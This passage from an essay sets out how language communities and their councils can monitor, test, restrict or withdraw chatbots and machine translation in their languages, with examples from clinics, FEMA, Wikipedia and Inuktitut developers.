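**A named person must respond.** The clinic's deputy manager must respond to a dangerous fault within one working day and to any other fault within two weeks, and a colleague takes over during holidays. The clinic pays for these hours, because otherwise the deputy manager will end up like ASHABot's experts. If the deadline for a dangerous fault passes without a decision, the chatbot goes offline. Similarly, under the Wikipedia editors' rule, the block follows the next failure without further warnings.

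Switching off the whole chatbot is a drastic step, and people will hesitate to take it if there is no alternative. The clinic can first return to the previous version if the vendor still offers it, block one subject or dialect, or have staff approve each answer before it goes out, as PROMPTS did with its Hausa answers until its developers trusted them. Under the contract, the council can withdraw the system entirely. Patients who open the chatbot after a withdrawal see a phone number and a short explanation in their own language.

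Nobody has tested this plan. Its weakest point is probably the monthly check, because after a year without problems the judges will start to skim.

### When the vendor owes the community nothing

Most communities have no contract with the company whose public chatbot their members use. The company may not know that the chatbot can produce text in their language, and it has no obligation to answer a letter from a language council.

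The council can still test the product. A judge can assess twenty cases in less than two hours, and the council could repeat the test twice a year. It can then publish advice for its members, with the date and the name of the product, for example that the chatbot is fine for practising greetings but shouldn't be used for questions about medicines. The council should leave requests for restricted knowledge out of the test, because they would end up on the company's servers.

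If a council can't reach the vendor, it can often turn to a buyer, such as a school or clinic that pays for a chatbot. The buyer has a contract with the vendor and usually has duties to the people it serves. FEMA, as the buyer, changed its rules for Alaska Native translations after the Merbok failure, although no Yugtun speaker had a contract with the company that produced the faulty translations. A council could ask the local clinic to adopt a monitoring plan like the one above, or to stop using the product in the community's language.

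Platforms that publish a system's output may also be able to restrict it. The Wikipedia editors restricted the paid translators without needing permission from the companies whose models the translators used. But someone has to check the output, and a company that runs a platform may remove one bad book and leave similar ones on sale, as Amazon did with the Cree titles.

A community can also build its own tools. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that developers across the Inuit homeland in Canada are still working on Inuktitut technology and argue that it needs to stay community-owned to defend against malicious uses of AI. A community that owns a system can withdraw it, but people can still use systems that others own.

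People may also have good reasons to use a system their community doesn't control. The team behind PROMPTS trained its own Swahili model because it didn't want mothers to wait for commercial models to improve, but the commercial models eventually outperformed it. A community that builds its own model may one day face the same choice between a system it controls and one that works better. Its test cases will remain useful either way, because the council can run them on whatever system people are using.
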